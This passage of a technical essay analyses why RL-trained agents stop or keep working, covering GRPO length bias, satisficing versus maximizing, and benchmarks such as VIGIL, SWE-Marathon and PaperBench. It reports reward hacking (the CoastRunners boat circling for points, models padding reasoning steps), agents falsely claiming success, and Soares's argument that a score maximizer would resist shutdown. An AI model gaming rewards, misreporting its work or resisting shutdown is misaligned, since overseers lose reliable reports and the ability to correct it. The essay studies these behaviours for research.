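The standard GRPO formula also divides each attempt's contribution by its length, which can favor stopping over continuing even when both earn the same reward. Suppose two attempts in the same group reach a passing patch after 20,000 tokens. One submits it immediately, and the other submits the same patch after 10,000 more tokens. Both have an advantage of +1, but each token has a weight of 1/20,000 in the shorter attempt and 1/30,000 in the longer one. Where the attempts diverge, the update therefore pushes 1.5 times as hard toward submitting as toward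 continuing. Without the division, the two pushes would be equally strong and would cancel out over many samples.

The bias is reversed for failing attempts. Each token in a short failure gets a larger penalty than each token in a long one, so the update discourages short failures most. According to *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025), Liu and colleagues identified this bias in 2025 and proposed a corrected algorithm, Dr. GRPO. It doesn't divide by length or by the standard deviation. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that this makes the updates noisier.

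*What Broke & Why* (2026) instead attributes the bias to averaging over all the tokens in a batch, and recommends dividing by each response's own length as the cure. But dividing by length produces the symptom it describes, in which the penalty for a long wrong answer is spread thinly over many tokens. The analysis by Liu and colleagues also fits the mathematics of policy gradients better. The gradient of the expected reward sums the contributions of an attempt's tokens rather than averaging them, so dividing by the attempt's own length departs from it.

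The bias can be strong enough to override the reward. Suppose that the patch at 20,000 tokens passes with probability 0.8, that another 10,000 tokens of work would raise this to 0.85, and that the group's average reward is 0.5. If extra work doesn't reduce the reward, a reward maximizer continues. But the average push toward submitting is (0.8 − 0.5)/20,000, or 0.000015, while the average push toward continuing is (0.85 − 0.5)/30,000, or about 0.000012, ignoring the standard deviation, which affects both equally. The update therefore favors the less reliable patch. If the group's average were 0.75, the update would favor continuing. An agent trained with this rule might stop too early to be reward-optimal because of a detail of the training code rather than an aspiration level.

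It is unclear how much this bias matters in practice. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the effect as modest in GRPO, because the contributions of correct and incorrect responses roughly balance, and larger in a related algorithm called GSPO. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026), a small model trained with GRPO tended to give longer responses when it was incorrect than when it was correct. That fits the predicted bias, although difficult questions could also produce long, wrong answers. Both studies concern single written responses, where the end of the response is the counterpart of submission, so they are only indirect evidence about coding agents.

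A length penalty in the reward can also interact with the update rule. Under the per-token penalty, the group's average penalty includes zeros for the incorrect responses. If half of the responses are correct and those average 4,000 tokens, GRPO in effect compares each correct response with a length of 2,000 tokens. A 4,000-token correct response then counts as 2,000 tokens too long, which *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) describes as an exaggerated penalty. This weakens the push toward correct responses in general, but it doesn't strengthen the preference for the shorter of two correct responses, because the group's average cancels out when they are compared.

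### Discarding attempts that run too long

Some training setups discard attempts that hit a limit, so these attempts have no effect on the network and the agent doesn't learn to avoid running out of budget. If they were given a reward of 0 instead, they would have a negative advantage in any group with some successes, and the update would make whatever the agent did in them less likely, including its failure to submit.

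DeepSWE's developers reported that discarding such attempts made training more stable for DeepSWE, another coding agent. Golubev and colleagues urge caution because overlong attempts in their setup often involved the agent getting stuck repeating itself. If training never penalizes this repetition, it can become more common. When Song and colleagues tried DeepSWE's method on their own agent, the reward fell steadily and training collapsed. They suggest that the results differ because DeepSWE was trained on simpler tasks and without a preliminary imitation stage. The effect of discarding attempts seems to depend on what the agent already does when it runs out of budget.

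### What coding agents learned to do with their budget

Song and colleagues use a setup that removes most of the pressure to submit early. Their reward has no penalty for extra steps before the limit, and they replaced GRPO's division by length with division by a fixed constant. After every turn, the agent is also told how many turns it has left, so it can work close to the limit with little risk of running out of turns before it submits.

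Before reinforcement learning, the researchers had trained the model to imitate successful attempts by other models. As they added demonstrations, its average attempt shortened from about 115 turns to 94. Reinforcement learning then lengthened it to about 111. In the final evaluation, the agent most often finished between turns 120 and 140; the limit was 150. It solved 61.4% of the issues, up from 57.8% before reinforcement learning.

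This is how an agent might behave if the reward left it free to use its budget. But the researchers did not test the change in length normalization on its own, so it's unclear how much that change contributed. The longer attempts may also have earned more reward, since the agent used many of the additional turns to run tests and edit code, which could have raised its chance of passing the tests that determined its reward.

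The agent in *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* changed in the opposite way, even though its reward was plainly binary. Later in training it ran fewer tests before submitting, although it had a testing tool and reminders to use it. A separate language model that revised the agent's tools during training eventually made the patch-preparation tool run the related tests automatically.

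## When the agent cannot be sure that it has succeeded

The argument for stopping at the first success depends on the agent being able to run the tests that decide its reward. If the grader is hidden, the agent doesn't see the result until it has submitted, and a patch may pass every test the agent can run and still fail. An agent that maximizes binary reward then has a reason to keep working on a solution that already looks acceptable, because more checking can raise the chance that it passes.

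### How much checking is worthwhile

Suppose an agent has a patch that will pass the hidden grader with probability 0.8 and otherwise contains a single fault. A round of checking, such as writing and running a new test, finds the fault, if there is one, half the time, and the agent then fixes it. The first round therefore adds 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 to the chance of passing.

If the round finds the fault, the agent fixes it and submits, since the patch is now certain to pass. If the round is clean, the agent has some evidence that there was no fault. Clean rounds occur with probability 0.9, and the patch is good in 0.8/0.9, or about 89%, of those cases. After n clean rounds in a row, the chance that a fault remains is

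0.2 × 0.5ⁿ / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5ⁿ),

and another round adds half of that to the chance of passing:

| Clean rounds so far | Chance that the patch passes | Added by another round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.800 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.889 | 0.056 |
| 2 | 0.941 | 0.029 |
| 3 | 0.970 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.985 | 0.008 |

If each round reduces the return by 0.02, a reward maximizer stops after three clean rounds. It needs to look only one round ahead, because the gain from each further round only shrinks. With this plan, the patch passes 97.5% of the time and the agent runs 2.75 rounds on average, so its expected return is 0.92. The expected return from submitting the first version is 0.80.

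The stopping point changes slowly as the penalty for each round falls. The gain from another round roughly halves with each clean round, so halving the penalty adds about one more round. With a penalty of 0.001 the agent stops after seven clean rounds, and with a penalty of one millionth it stops after seventeen.

If checking carries no penalty, the agent never has a reason to stop, because the chance of a remaining fault never reaches zero. An agent that must submit to earn anything then has no optimal policy, because submitting one round later is always better than submitting now, but never submitting earns nothing. If the number of rounds is limited, the optimal policy is to check until just enough rounds remain to submit.

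The stopping rule for the agent that loses 0.02 a round is equivalent to a confidence threshold. Another round is worthwhile as long as half the remaining doubt exceeds 0.02, so the agent stops once it is at least 96% sure that it has succeeded. A satisficer that aimed for a passing patch and tolerated 4% doubt would stop at the same moment. Reverdy and colleagues gave their satisficing learner a tolerance of this kind, and it too never settled when the tolerance was zero.

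### Paperclips and a cauldron

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a finite goal may not make an agent stop if it loses nothing by checking its work. His example is an AI meant to make exactly one million paperclips. Even when it seems to have made them, it may give some probability to having imagined them or having false memories. Bostrom thought the AI would quite possibly always expect more from continuing than from halting, and so would keep building infrastructure. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group summary of the chapter, makes the same point about an agent that wants only ten paperclips.

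Nate Soares made a similar argument in a talk at Google while he was head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies how to control very capable AI. The transcript is MIRI's *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome* (2017). His example comes from the film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron. Soares imagined the broom as a program that looks for actions with a high expected score, where the score is 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty.

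The broom gets no extra points for extra buckets, but it maximizes the expected score, which here is the probability that the cauldron is full. If it is 99.9% sure and has spare resources, it will use them to become a little surer. It might fetch more water in case the cauldron has a leak or "full" means slightly above the brim. Soares added that a system would have an incentive to prevent a shutdown if it could recognize that the shutdown would lower the expected score.

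The broom has the same two-valued payoff as Simon's satisficer, which gains nothing from more information once it has found a satisfactory option. Unlike the broom, Simon's satisficer knows which options are satisfactory. An agent that maximizes this payoff but is unsure whether an option is satisfactory may keep searching for as long as its resources last.

### What removes the incentive to check

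The usual reply is that a small penalty is enough to make such an agent stop. At 99.9% confidence, the broom can gain at most 0.001 from all future checking, so it should stop if the next useful action carries a penalty larger than that. Soares's talk lists things that Mickey cares about but left out of the broom's score, including a flooded workshop, which counts as −10. If the score included this, a bucket that raised the chance of a flood by one in ten thousand would add an expected penalty of 0.001, which is the most the broom could gain by checking.

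Soares's argument therefore depends on the agent having spare resources. An agent with other uses for its time and materials has to give something up to check again.

Some penalties, however, would not stop the broom from checking. Discounting discourages a coding agent from checking because checking delays submission, and the reward arrives only when the agent submits. But the cauldron is already full, so if the broom cares only about how soon it was filled, checking afterward delays nothing. A penalty for each of the agent's own actions would also fail if the agent could start a separate program that kept checking on its behalf. And a drawback deters the agent only if it counts in the agent's objective. An action with a penalty of one millionth and a gain of one thousandth is worthwhile to the agent even if it causes enormous damage to other people.

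The incentive also disappears if the environment certifies success and ends the episode. A chess program that has delivered checkmate cannot improve its result by examining the board again. A deadline has a similar effect. A broom that must have the cauldron full at noon can achieve nothing by working later, although it may check repeatedly until then.

Certification works on an agent that wants the reward for the episode, because the reward is settled when the episode ends. An agent that cares about the paperclips themselves, and can still act, might doubt the certificate just as it doubts its own count. Bostrom's argument remains a concern for agents whose goals extend beyond the episode and for which checking has almost no downside. It doesn't imply that a maximizer trained on short episodes, where checking has a significant downside, should check forever, so the fact that coding agents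 eventually submit is little evidence against maximizing.

### Reaching a goal without reporting it

An agent that keeps working after its first success may be checking its work, or may not have noticed that it succeeded. Most benchmarks cannot distinguish either case from a failure to do the task. *Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) introduces VIGIL, a test that scores whether an agent reaches the goal separately from whether it correctly reports reaching it.

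The agents are models that take images and text and act in simulated houses. A typical task is to walk to a refrigerator and open it. The agent sees only what a camera at its position would show, and it is not told whether an action worked. To succeed overall, it has to reach the goal and then end the episode with a correct report, within a limit of 5 to 40 steps depending on the task.

Over 1,000 episodes, Doubao-Seed-1.8 reached the goal in 40.4% and InternVL3.5-38B in 39.9%, but Doubao succeeded overall in 37.1% and InternVL in only 17.4%. In 201 of the 399 episodes in which InternVL reached the goal, it never submitted a report. Instead, it mostly kept issuing movement commands until the budget ran out.

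This is a poor way to maximize overall success, though it could be mistaken for the behavior of Soares's broom. A false report and a missing report both score zero, so an agent that knew its budget was about to run out should report success however unsure it was. Chen and colleagues calculated that InternVL's score would have risen from 17.4% to 29.1% if every episode had ended with a report of "success", even though this rule fails every task that requires reporting a state such as "open" or "closed". InternVL's policy was therefore far from optimal under VIGIL's scoring, though nothing suggests that InternVL was trained on that scoring.

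Other models stopped too readily. Claude Sonnet 4 gave a false report in 69.9% of episodes and GPT-5.4 in 54.0%. Across the ten models the researchers examined most closely, 65% to 88% of false claims of success came when the agent had made no measurable progress on the task. The researchers suggest that the models may have misjudged the situation or may use the report as a default way to end the task, but their data cannot distinguish between these explanations. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) also lists both continuing after a task is complete and stopping before it is complete among the common failures of agents.

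When the agents reported correctly, they did so on average 0.9 to 1.9 steps after first reaching the goal, so they stopped at the first acceptable solution with hardly any checking. In one task, the agent had to say whether a microwave in front of it was open or closed. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 correctly said "closed" and Doubao said "open", all after two of the five allowed steps. If Doubao was sure of its answer, even a maximizer in its position would have seen no reason to look again.

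A further experiment gave the agents more information but kept the scoring the same. After each action, the software reported whether they had been too far from an object to use it and whether something had blocked their path. It still didn't report whether they had reached the goal. With this information, Claude Sonnet 4 worked for 10.8 steps on average instead of 6.8, and its rate of false reports fell by 23 percentage points. Its overall success rate rose by only 0.9 points, partly because it ran out of steps more often.

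Better information did not help every model. InternVL hit fewer obstacles but failed to report about as often as before. The instructions also had a limited effect. The standard prompt warns agents not to claim success merely because it looks plausible. Removing this warning changed overall success by at most 4.8 points for 20 openly available model configurations.

### Passing the visible tests

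Coding agents usually have more evidence than a camera image provides, but their own tests can also mislead them. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 20 large software projects with time limits of 2 to 10 hours. Most projects come with tests that the agent can run, but stricter hidden checks decide the reward. No system tested solved more than 30% of the projects.

In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 was writing a C compiler and submitted it as final near the end of its time, with 778 of 780 visible tests passing. The task required every test to pass, so the run received no credit.

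Uncertainty about a hidden grader can't fully explain why the agent stopped here, because it had seen the two tests fail. If it knew the grading rule, it knew that submitting would earn zero. A maximizer of binary reward would then have kept working unless it thought the faults could not be fixed or were not worth the effort. If the agent expected credit for each passing test, it may have thought it was getting 99.7% of the reward, but a satisficer content with 99% would also have submitted. The agent also could not weigh further work against the time remaining, because Desai and colleagues did not tell agents the time limit.

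A second run is a better example of misplaced confidence. The same model had to complete an interpreter for WebAssembly, a low-level code format that web browsers can run. The model submitted its work after its own test program reported 34,212 passes and no failures. The official tests were stricter and included inputs that a correct interpreter must reject. The agent's test program had silently accepted some of these, so the submission failed.

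Running the same tests again would not have helped. In the earlier checking example, every round had an independent chance of finding the fault. Suppose instead that the check always catches half of all faults and never catches the rest. The first round still adds 0.1 to the chance of passing, and a clean result still raises the agent's confidence to about 89%. But a maximizer now gains nothing from a second round, even if running it uses no resources. To find the remaining faults, it would need a different kind of check. An agent that treated the rounds as independent would be 97% confident after three clean results, when it should still be about 89% confident.

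The researchers had GPT-5.5 classify 526 failures from ten of the tasks. It attributed 40 to stopping early and 21 to poor checking of the agent's own work, compared with 165 in which the agent ran out of time. It also found some weakness in the agent's testing in 524 of the 526. These labels come from a single model, and a weakness present in nearly every failure does little to explain why a particular agent stopped. Still, the labels suggest that agents often lacked the evidence to justify submitting. An agent can also be too doubtful, as Song and colleagues' agent was when it kept running tests stricter than its task required.

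### Requiring evidence before an agent may stop

The software around an agent can prevent it from finishing until it has shown evidence for its answer. Liu (2026), in *When May an Agent Stop?*, tested such a rule, called evidence-carrying termination. To declare a task complete, the agent has to submit a certificate that links each part of its answer to a recorded tool result. A program checks that the results exist, that they concern the right entity and dates, and that recalculating the answer from them gives the same value. If any check fails, the agent has to continue.

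Liu compared this rule with three other ways of deciding when to stop, on small synthetic tasks such as looking up or adding figures. All four used the same planning setup, instructions and tools. Some runs began when the agent already had all the evidence it needed, and others when some was missing but could still be found.

In the main comparison, 66 runs under each rule began with missing evidence. A controller of an existing type, in which a fairly permissive critic approves the stop, ended 40 of these runs without adequate support, while evidence-carrying termination ended none that way. Over all 132 runs under each rule, evidence-carrying termination produced 97 supported answers and the controller 92, so it did not prevent premature stops simply by never finishing. It used about 0.9 more turns and 4,653 more tokens per run than the controller.

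A language model that read the whole record and judged whether the agent was finished made both kinds of error more often. It allowed 18 premature stops in the 66 incomplete runs and wrongly made the agent continue in 21 of the 66 runs that began with complete evidence.

The planner's configuration was the same throughout, so these differences in stopping came mainly from the harness, the software around the model. An observer who saw only the finished runs might describe one agent as careless and another as thorough, even though both used the same model. The result is limited to synthetic tasks, and someone has to specify in advance what a complete answer requires. The certificate also shows only that the record supports the answer. If a tool recorded a false value, a wrong answer could still pass, so Liu does not claim that the method establishes truth. An agent that wants the answer to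 be true could therefore have a reason to check the tool even after getting a valid certificate, while an agent that wants approval would have no such reason.

### One objective, several stopping points

Even when no harness controls when they stop, agents with identical objectives can stop at different times because their beliefs differ. Suppose three agents all maximize the same binary reward, minus 0.02 for each round of checking, and have the same patch from the first example. One estimates that the patch has a 98% chance of passing and submits it immediately. Another correctly estimates 80% and stops after three rounds that find no fault. The third estimates 50% and stops after five such rounds. An agent that correctly estimated 80% but thought each round had only a one-in-twenty chance of catching an existing fault would also submit immediately, because it would expect a round to raise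 the chance of passing by only 0.01.

An immediate submission therefore has several possible explanations when the patch really has an 80% chance of passing. The agent may be an overconfident maximizer. It may know the true odds but face a penalty of more than 0.1 per round. Or it may be a satisficer for which an 80% chance is good enough. With a hidden grader, the agent's confidence and its objective both affect when it stops, and you can't tell from the stop alone how much each contributed. Telling the agent the true odds, without changing the reward or the penalties, would help to separate these explanations, because the overconfident maximizer would start checking while the other two would still submit.

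## Reward schemes under which a maximizer keeps going

Under binary reward, an agent that has an acceptable solution gains nothing from a better one. To find out whether it would try for a better one if that paid, an observer has to change the reward. The running example shows how each change would affect a maximizer. As before, an attempt's quality is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, a solution passes at 0.7, and the agent sees every quality. But attempts now carry no penalty, γ is 1, and the agent can make one attempt per step for 20 steps or submit sooner. (The last scheme in the table allows 100 steps.)

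| Reward | Maximizer of that reward | Satisficer with aspiration level 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for ending with a passing solution | Indifferent after its first success; earns 1 either way | Submits its first success, after about 3.3 attempts; earns 1 |
| The quality of the best attempt | Makes all 20 attempts; expects 0.95 | Submits its first success; expects 0.85 |
| 1 for each step with a passing solution in hand | Holds its solution until time runs out; expects about 17.7 | Submits its first success; earns 1 |
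| 1 for each passing attempt | Makes all 20 attempts; expects 6 | Submits its first success; earns 1 |
| 0.1 for each step before finishing and 1 for finishing, within 100 steps | Finishes on the last step; earns 10.9 | Finishes right after its first success; expects about 1.3 |

The satisficer does the same thing in every row because its aspiration level applies to the quality of the solution, not to the reward.

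The first row is a tie, so even if a maximizer made all 20 attempts, that would not show that it cared about quality. Graded reward breaks the tie if the environment scores the best attempt rather than the last. The best of n attempts has an average quality of n/(n + 1), which is about 0.95 for n = 20. Suppose the agent's third attempt scores 0.85. If it makes the other 17 attempts, it can expect a final score of about 0.95 and cannot get less than 0.85. A maximizer therefore keeps going, while the satisficer submits its third attempt.

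But the incentive weakens quickly. From 0.85, the next attempt alone adds only about 0.01 on average, and an agent that always stopped after ten attempts would average 0.91, only 0.04 less than the maximum. Training might not remove such a small shortfall, so an agent that leaves a few attempts unused may just be a slightly imperfect maximizer.

### Repeating a success and putting off the finish

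Graded reward is the only scheme in the table that gives the maximizer a reason to look for a better solution. Under the three schemes below it, the maximizer keeps going without needing to find a better one.

If every step with a passing solution earns 1, an agent that has one keeps earning reward until it submits. NoisyObs, another of the test tasks from Freire and colleagues, has a similar reward. The agent starts in a corner of a small grid and earns reward for staying at the center. Like the robot arm that held its block on the target, an agent that stays there until time runs out may be maximizing reward, but a satisficer whose goal was only to reach the center might stay there too. An observer could tell them apart only by letting the agent end the episode early, which the satisficer might do and the maximizer would not.

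A reward for progress can make an agent put off finishing, as with the agent that hovered next to its goal. Here the agent earns 0.1 per step, or 10 over 100 steps, and a bonus of 1 for finishing. If it can finish at any step, it should wait until the last one and collect both. A larger bonus would not make it finish sooner, because the bonus would still be available at the end. Discounting could make it finish sooner, because waiting one step changes the return from 1 to 0.1 + γ. If γ is below 0.9, a maximizer finishes at once.

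An agent that OpenAI trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners shows both effects. Most people take the aim of the game to be finishing the race quickly, but players score by hitting targets along the route. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) explains that the researchers had assumed the score would reflect progress in the race. But the targets reappear after a while, and the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored about 20% more on average than human players, and more than it could have scored by completing the course normally.

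The agent earned points for every repeated hit, and it could not finish the race without leaving the lagoon. A points maximizer would have circled too, so the circling does not show that the agent had an unusually strong desire for points. A policy that had only learned a route around the lagoon would also have circled.

DeepMind (2020) uses the boat to explain that extra rewards for progress can change which policy is best unless they are potential-based. A potential-based reward gives each state a value Φ and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for a move from state s to state s′. With γ = 1, the boat would lose as much by moving away from a target as it had gained by approaching it, so a full circle would add nothing.

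Language models can learn to pad their work in the same way. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, trained a small model on math problems with a reward for a correct answer plus a second model's score for each reasoning step. In one solution, the first five steps scored above 0.9 each, but a later step containing only the word "nothing" still scored 0.13. The model had learned to add many such steps, which brought the solution's total above 146. The model solved fewer problems than one trained with a reward for correct answers alone.

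One remedy Gao and colleagues tested subtracts a threshold from every score and replaces positive results with zero, so an extra step can never raise the total. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) achieved something similar in *Stop Summation* by using the lowest step score instead of the sum. When they used the sum, the model learned to write out preliminary thinking without ever solving the problem.

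The scoring formula can also shorten the work. *ScalePRM* (2025) reports that models split simple operations into many small steps when part of the reward was the average score of the steps. When the reward was instead divided by the number of steps, they put the whole solution into one step. The number of steps was therefore a poor guide to how much effort the models were inclined to make.

### Training for the best of several attempts

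The graded scheme with 20 free attempts has a close counterpart in language model training. Users can sample several answers from a model and keep the best one, and some researchers now train for that best answer directly. With binary reward, they maximize pass@k, the probability that at least one of k answers is correct. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) credits Walder and Karkhanis with extending this to graded rewards as max@k, the expected reward of the best of k answers.

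Which of two policies is better can depend on whether they are scored by average reward or by max@k, the best reward in k attempts. Suppose one policy always produces a solution of quality 0.7, and another produces qualities spread evenly between 0 and 1. With one attempt, the reliable policy is better, averaging 0.7 against 0.5. With three attempts, the varied policy's best solution averages 0.75, and with 20 it averages 0.95, while the reliable policy stays at 0.7. Training that maximizes the reward of single attempts can therefore produce a policy that delivers 0.7 every time, which might look like satisficing. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that even policies with the same average reward can differ in max@k, because the best of k depends strongly on how often a policy produces very good results.

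Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) observed a mild version of this effect in *The Best of N Worlds*. They trained a coding model with a reward equal to the fraction of tests its program passed. Its chance of solving a test problem in one attempt rose from 21.1% to 25.7%, but its chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts fell from 54.1% to 51.6%. They suggest that training had made its answers less diverse.

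An alternative is to train for max@k. The method samples several answers to a problem and forms every possible group of k answers. Each answer's credit is the sum of the best rewards in the groups that contain it, divided by the total number of groups. Suppose four answers earn 0.2, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Ordinary training compares each reward with the average of 0.575, so it makes the 0.7 answer more likely. With k = 2, the answers get credits of 0.35, 0.35, 0.383 and 0.45. The average credit is 0.383, so the update neither favors nor discourages the 0.7 answer. With k = 3, that answer's credit is below average and the same as that of the 0.2 answer.

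The gains from this training were modest. On a benchmark of basic Python problems, the method reached a max@128 of 0.710, compared with 0.673 for the next best method, and the differences on four other benchmarks were smaller. Training for a particular k also does not guarantee the best result at that k. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that its method achieved a higher pass@16 than a method that optimized pass@16 directly.

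Bagirov and colleagues' training does not teach a model when to stop, because the model writes each answer independently and the researchers fix the number of answers in advance. *Theoretical Foundations of max@k Reinforcement Learning* (Poiani, Bernasconi and Celli, 2026) studies an agent that also has a fixed number of attempts but remembers the earlier ones. In the paper's example, the agent has two attempts and only the better one counts. A safe action usually yields 0.5, and a risky one yields 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise.

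Suppose the safe action fails one time in five. The best plan is to try it first. If it works, the agent should gamble for 1 on its second attempt, since it has nothing to lose, and if it fails, the agent should try the safe action again. This plan yields 0.58 on average, while playing safe once and gambling once regardless of the first result yields 0.55. An agent that takes the modest option first may therefore be a maximizer. The second attempt is better evidence, because a satisficer content with 0.5 would have no reason to gamble after getting it. Poiani and colleagues prove that an optimal agent needs to know only its current state, its best result from earlier attempts and its reward so far in the current one.

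Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, trained a language model to write kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors, and to improve them over several turns. A correct kernel earned 0.3 plus its speed relative to a reference program. The reward for each turn was either the discounted sum of the scores from that turn on, which favors many good kernels, or the highest discounted score among them, which favors a single excellent one. The sum, with a discount factor of 0.4, gave the best results over eight turns, so a reward that favors the best kernel in theory may not be the one that produces it. The number of turns was again fixed, so the model could not choose to stop early.

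Some researchers go further and train a model on a single problem, for which only the best solution matters. Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, did this with a method called TTT-Discover. Their policy can do badly on average as long as it beats the previous record once. In place of the average reward, they maximize a quantity that *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026) writes, for a given starting solution, as

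(1/β) log E[exp(βR)],

where R is the reward and β determines how much the highest rewards count. As β approaches 0, this becomes the average reward, and as β grows, it approaches the maximum. The policy that always produces 0.7 has a value of 0.7 at every β. The policy with evenly spread qualities has a value of about 0.5 when β is close to 0, 0.70 when β is 6 and 0.77 when β is 10. So once β exceeds about 6, a maximizer of this quantity prefers the varied policy.

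In one test, TTT-Discover generated 25,600 kernels for a matrix operation while training the model that wrote them. The best kernel ran in 1,161 microseconds, compared with 1,371 for the fastest human entry in an earlier competition. Without the extra training, the same model's best kernel took 5,390 microseconds with the same number of attempts. The procedure runs through all its rounds even after beating the record, then returns the best solution. But the program around the model, not the model itself, controls whether to make another attempt.

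### Raising the pass mark

An observer might prefer to keep the binary reward and raise the pass mark, say from 0.7 to 0.9. An agent that still submits the first solution of quality 0.7 or higher evidently has a fixed threshold. Only a third of its submissions would pass, since their qualities are spread evenly between 0.7 and 1. An agent that maximizes success and knows about the change would keep trying until it reached 0.9, which it would do about 88% of the time with 20 free attempts.

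However, a satisficer may take its aspiration level from the stated mark. If the user asks for 0.9, it treats 0.9 as good enough and behaves exactly like the maximizer of success. Raising the mark therefore reveals a fixed aspiration level, but it cannot distinguish a satisficer whose level adjusts from a maximizer. A fixed level does not prove satisficing either, since reward-maximizing training with a constant mark of 0.7 could have produced it.

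If each attempt carries a penalty, a higher mark can make the maximizer stop sooner. Reaching 0.7 takes 3.3 attempts on average, and reaching 0.9 takes ten. With a penalty of 0.15 per attempt, the expected total penalty is about 0.5 for a mark of 0.7 and 1.5 for a mark of 0.9. The reward is only 1, so at the higher mark the maximizer would give up at once, while a satisficer that had adopted the new mark would keep trying.

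Benchmarks sometimes report results at more than one threshold, which is different from giving a model a stricter requirement. Baronio and colleagues counted how often a model produced a correct kernel at least as fast as the reference program, and how often it produced one at least 1.5 times as fast. With 16 runs per task, their model and a version trained on single turns both met the lower threshold on 43% of tasks. They met the higher threshold on 20% and 16%, respectively. This shows a difference in what the models could produce, but not how either would respond to a stricter requirement, because the researchers applied both thresholds to the same finished runs.

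### Conditions for a clean test

Graded reward with no penalty for further attempts is a better test than a higher pass mark, because only the satisficer has a reason to stop at 0.7. But the result is easy to misread unless the test meets several conditions.

- The environment has to keep the best attempt. If the agent can submit only its latest attempt, it is in the position of Simon's house seller. With four attempts in total, a quality maximizer should accept anything above about 0.695 on the first, because that is what it can expect from the other three. An observer would wrongly take it for a satisficer with an aspiration level of about 0.7.

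- Further attempts have to be free and safe. Otherwise a quality maximizer may stop early, as it did at 0.7 when each attempt carried a penalty of 0.045, and the observer would mistake caution or thrift for contentment. Removing the penalty from the test may not be enough if the agent learned to work briefly under a length penalty in training.

- The agent has to know the budget and the scoring. A maximizer that believes the reward is binary may stop at 0.7, and one that does not know its budget may submit early in case time runs out. The observer would call both satisficers. The opposite mistake is possible too, since a satisficer that does not know how its work will score may continue only to make sure that it is good enough.

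- Improvement has to be possible for this agent. A maximizer that can't produce anything better than 0.8 has no reason to continue once it has reached 0.8 and knows its limits, but it would look satisfied. Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *daVinci-kernel*, describe a related problem, which they call "lazy optimization", where a model leaves a kernel unchanged or makes changes that do not speed it up. They also note that large speedups typically require coordinated changes over several turns, so a model may leave a kernel unimproved because the task is hard.

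- The score must have no ceiling that the agent can easily reach. If every quality above 0.8 earned the same score, the maximizer would reach the ceiling after five attempts on average, and might then stop. The observer would conclude that 0.8 was all it wanted. Binary reward is an extreme case, with the ceiling at the pass mark.

If all of these conditions hold, an agent that regularly stops at its first solution above 0.7, with most of its attempts unused, is not maximizing the score. Using every attempt is weaker evidence that an agent is maximizing. A satisficer with an aspiration level of 0.99 would also use all 20 attempts about 83% of the time, because it would rarely find a solution that good.

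## How agents stop when better work scores higher

Several benchmarks score agents on the quality of their work and let them decide when to stop. None is a clean test, but they show that agents often stop with most of their budget unused, and the results hint at why.

### Stopping with time left

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) asked agents to replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. For each paper, the agent wrote a code repository, which the researchers ran on a fresh machine. A language model graded the outcome against a rubric that the agent never saw. The 20 rubrics contain 8,316 requirements in total, and the score is the weighted share of requirements that the submission meets, so most further progress raises the score. Agents had up to 12 hours for each paper and could finish sooner.

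Every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet often stopped early, claiming either that it had completed the replication or that it had hit a problem it could not solve. Claude scored 21.0% on average, OpenAI's o1 13.2% and the smaller o3-mini 2.6%. An agent that scores 13% but claims to have replicated the whole paper has probably misjudged its work rather than settled for something good enough. An agent that gives up at an obstacle has not found an acceptable solution.

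The researchers also tried a version in which the agent could not finish early. The score of o1 rose to 24.4% and that of o3-mini to 8.5%, but Claude's fell to 16.1%. This version also had new prompts that encouraged the agent to work in small pieces. Claude had not often finished early before, so preventing it from doing so should have made little difference, and its lower score was probably due to the prompts. If the prompts could lower one model's score by five points, they may also explain part of o1's 11-point gain.

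o1 also may not have been able to do much with extra time. In a 36-hour run on four of the papers, its score mostly leveled off after the first hour. Over the full benchmark, raising the limit from 12 hours to 36 raised its score only from 24.4% to 26.0%. The version without early finishing must therefore have helped mainly by preventing very early stops, or through its prompts. Higher scores were certainly possible, since the best attempts by people with machine-learning training reached 41.4% on three of the papers after 48 hours, compared with 26.6% for o1. But these models are long superseded, so their results are weak evidence about current agents.

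Newer models can also stop far too early. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a run in which qwen3.7-max was supposed to carry out a research project. It wrote a hypothesis and some criteria for rejecting it, said it was ready for the next instruction, and ended the run after four turns and about 65 seconds. It had run no experiments and scored 0. A chat assistant hands a conversation back to the user this way, but the task required the model to continue on its own.

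Agents that do finish substantial work also differ widely in how long they take. In ProgramBench, an agent gets a compiled program with its documentation and must write new source code that behaves the same way, without seeing the tests used to score it. GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's Codex harness, stopped after about 30 minutes almost regardless of how complex the program was, and scored 82.0%. Claude Opus 5, in Anthropic's Claude Code harness, worked for a median of 93 minutes and scored 96.8%.

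The comparison does not show that Sol lost 15 points by stopping early, because the two agents differed in both model and harness. Longer work also does not always bring a much higher score. Of their predecessors, Opus 4.8 worked for 85 minutes on average and passed 65.1% of the tests, while GPT-5.5 worked for 17.5 minutes and passed 60.5%. The harness matters too, since GPT-5.6 took about 2.5 times as many turns in Claude Code as in Codex.

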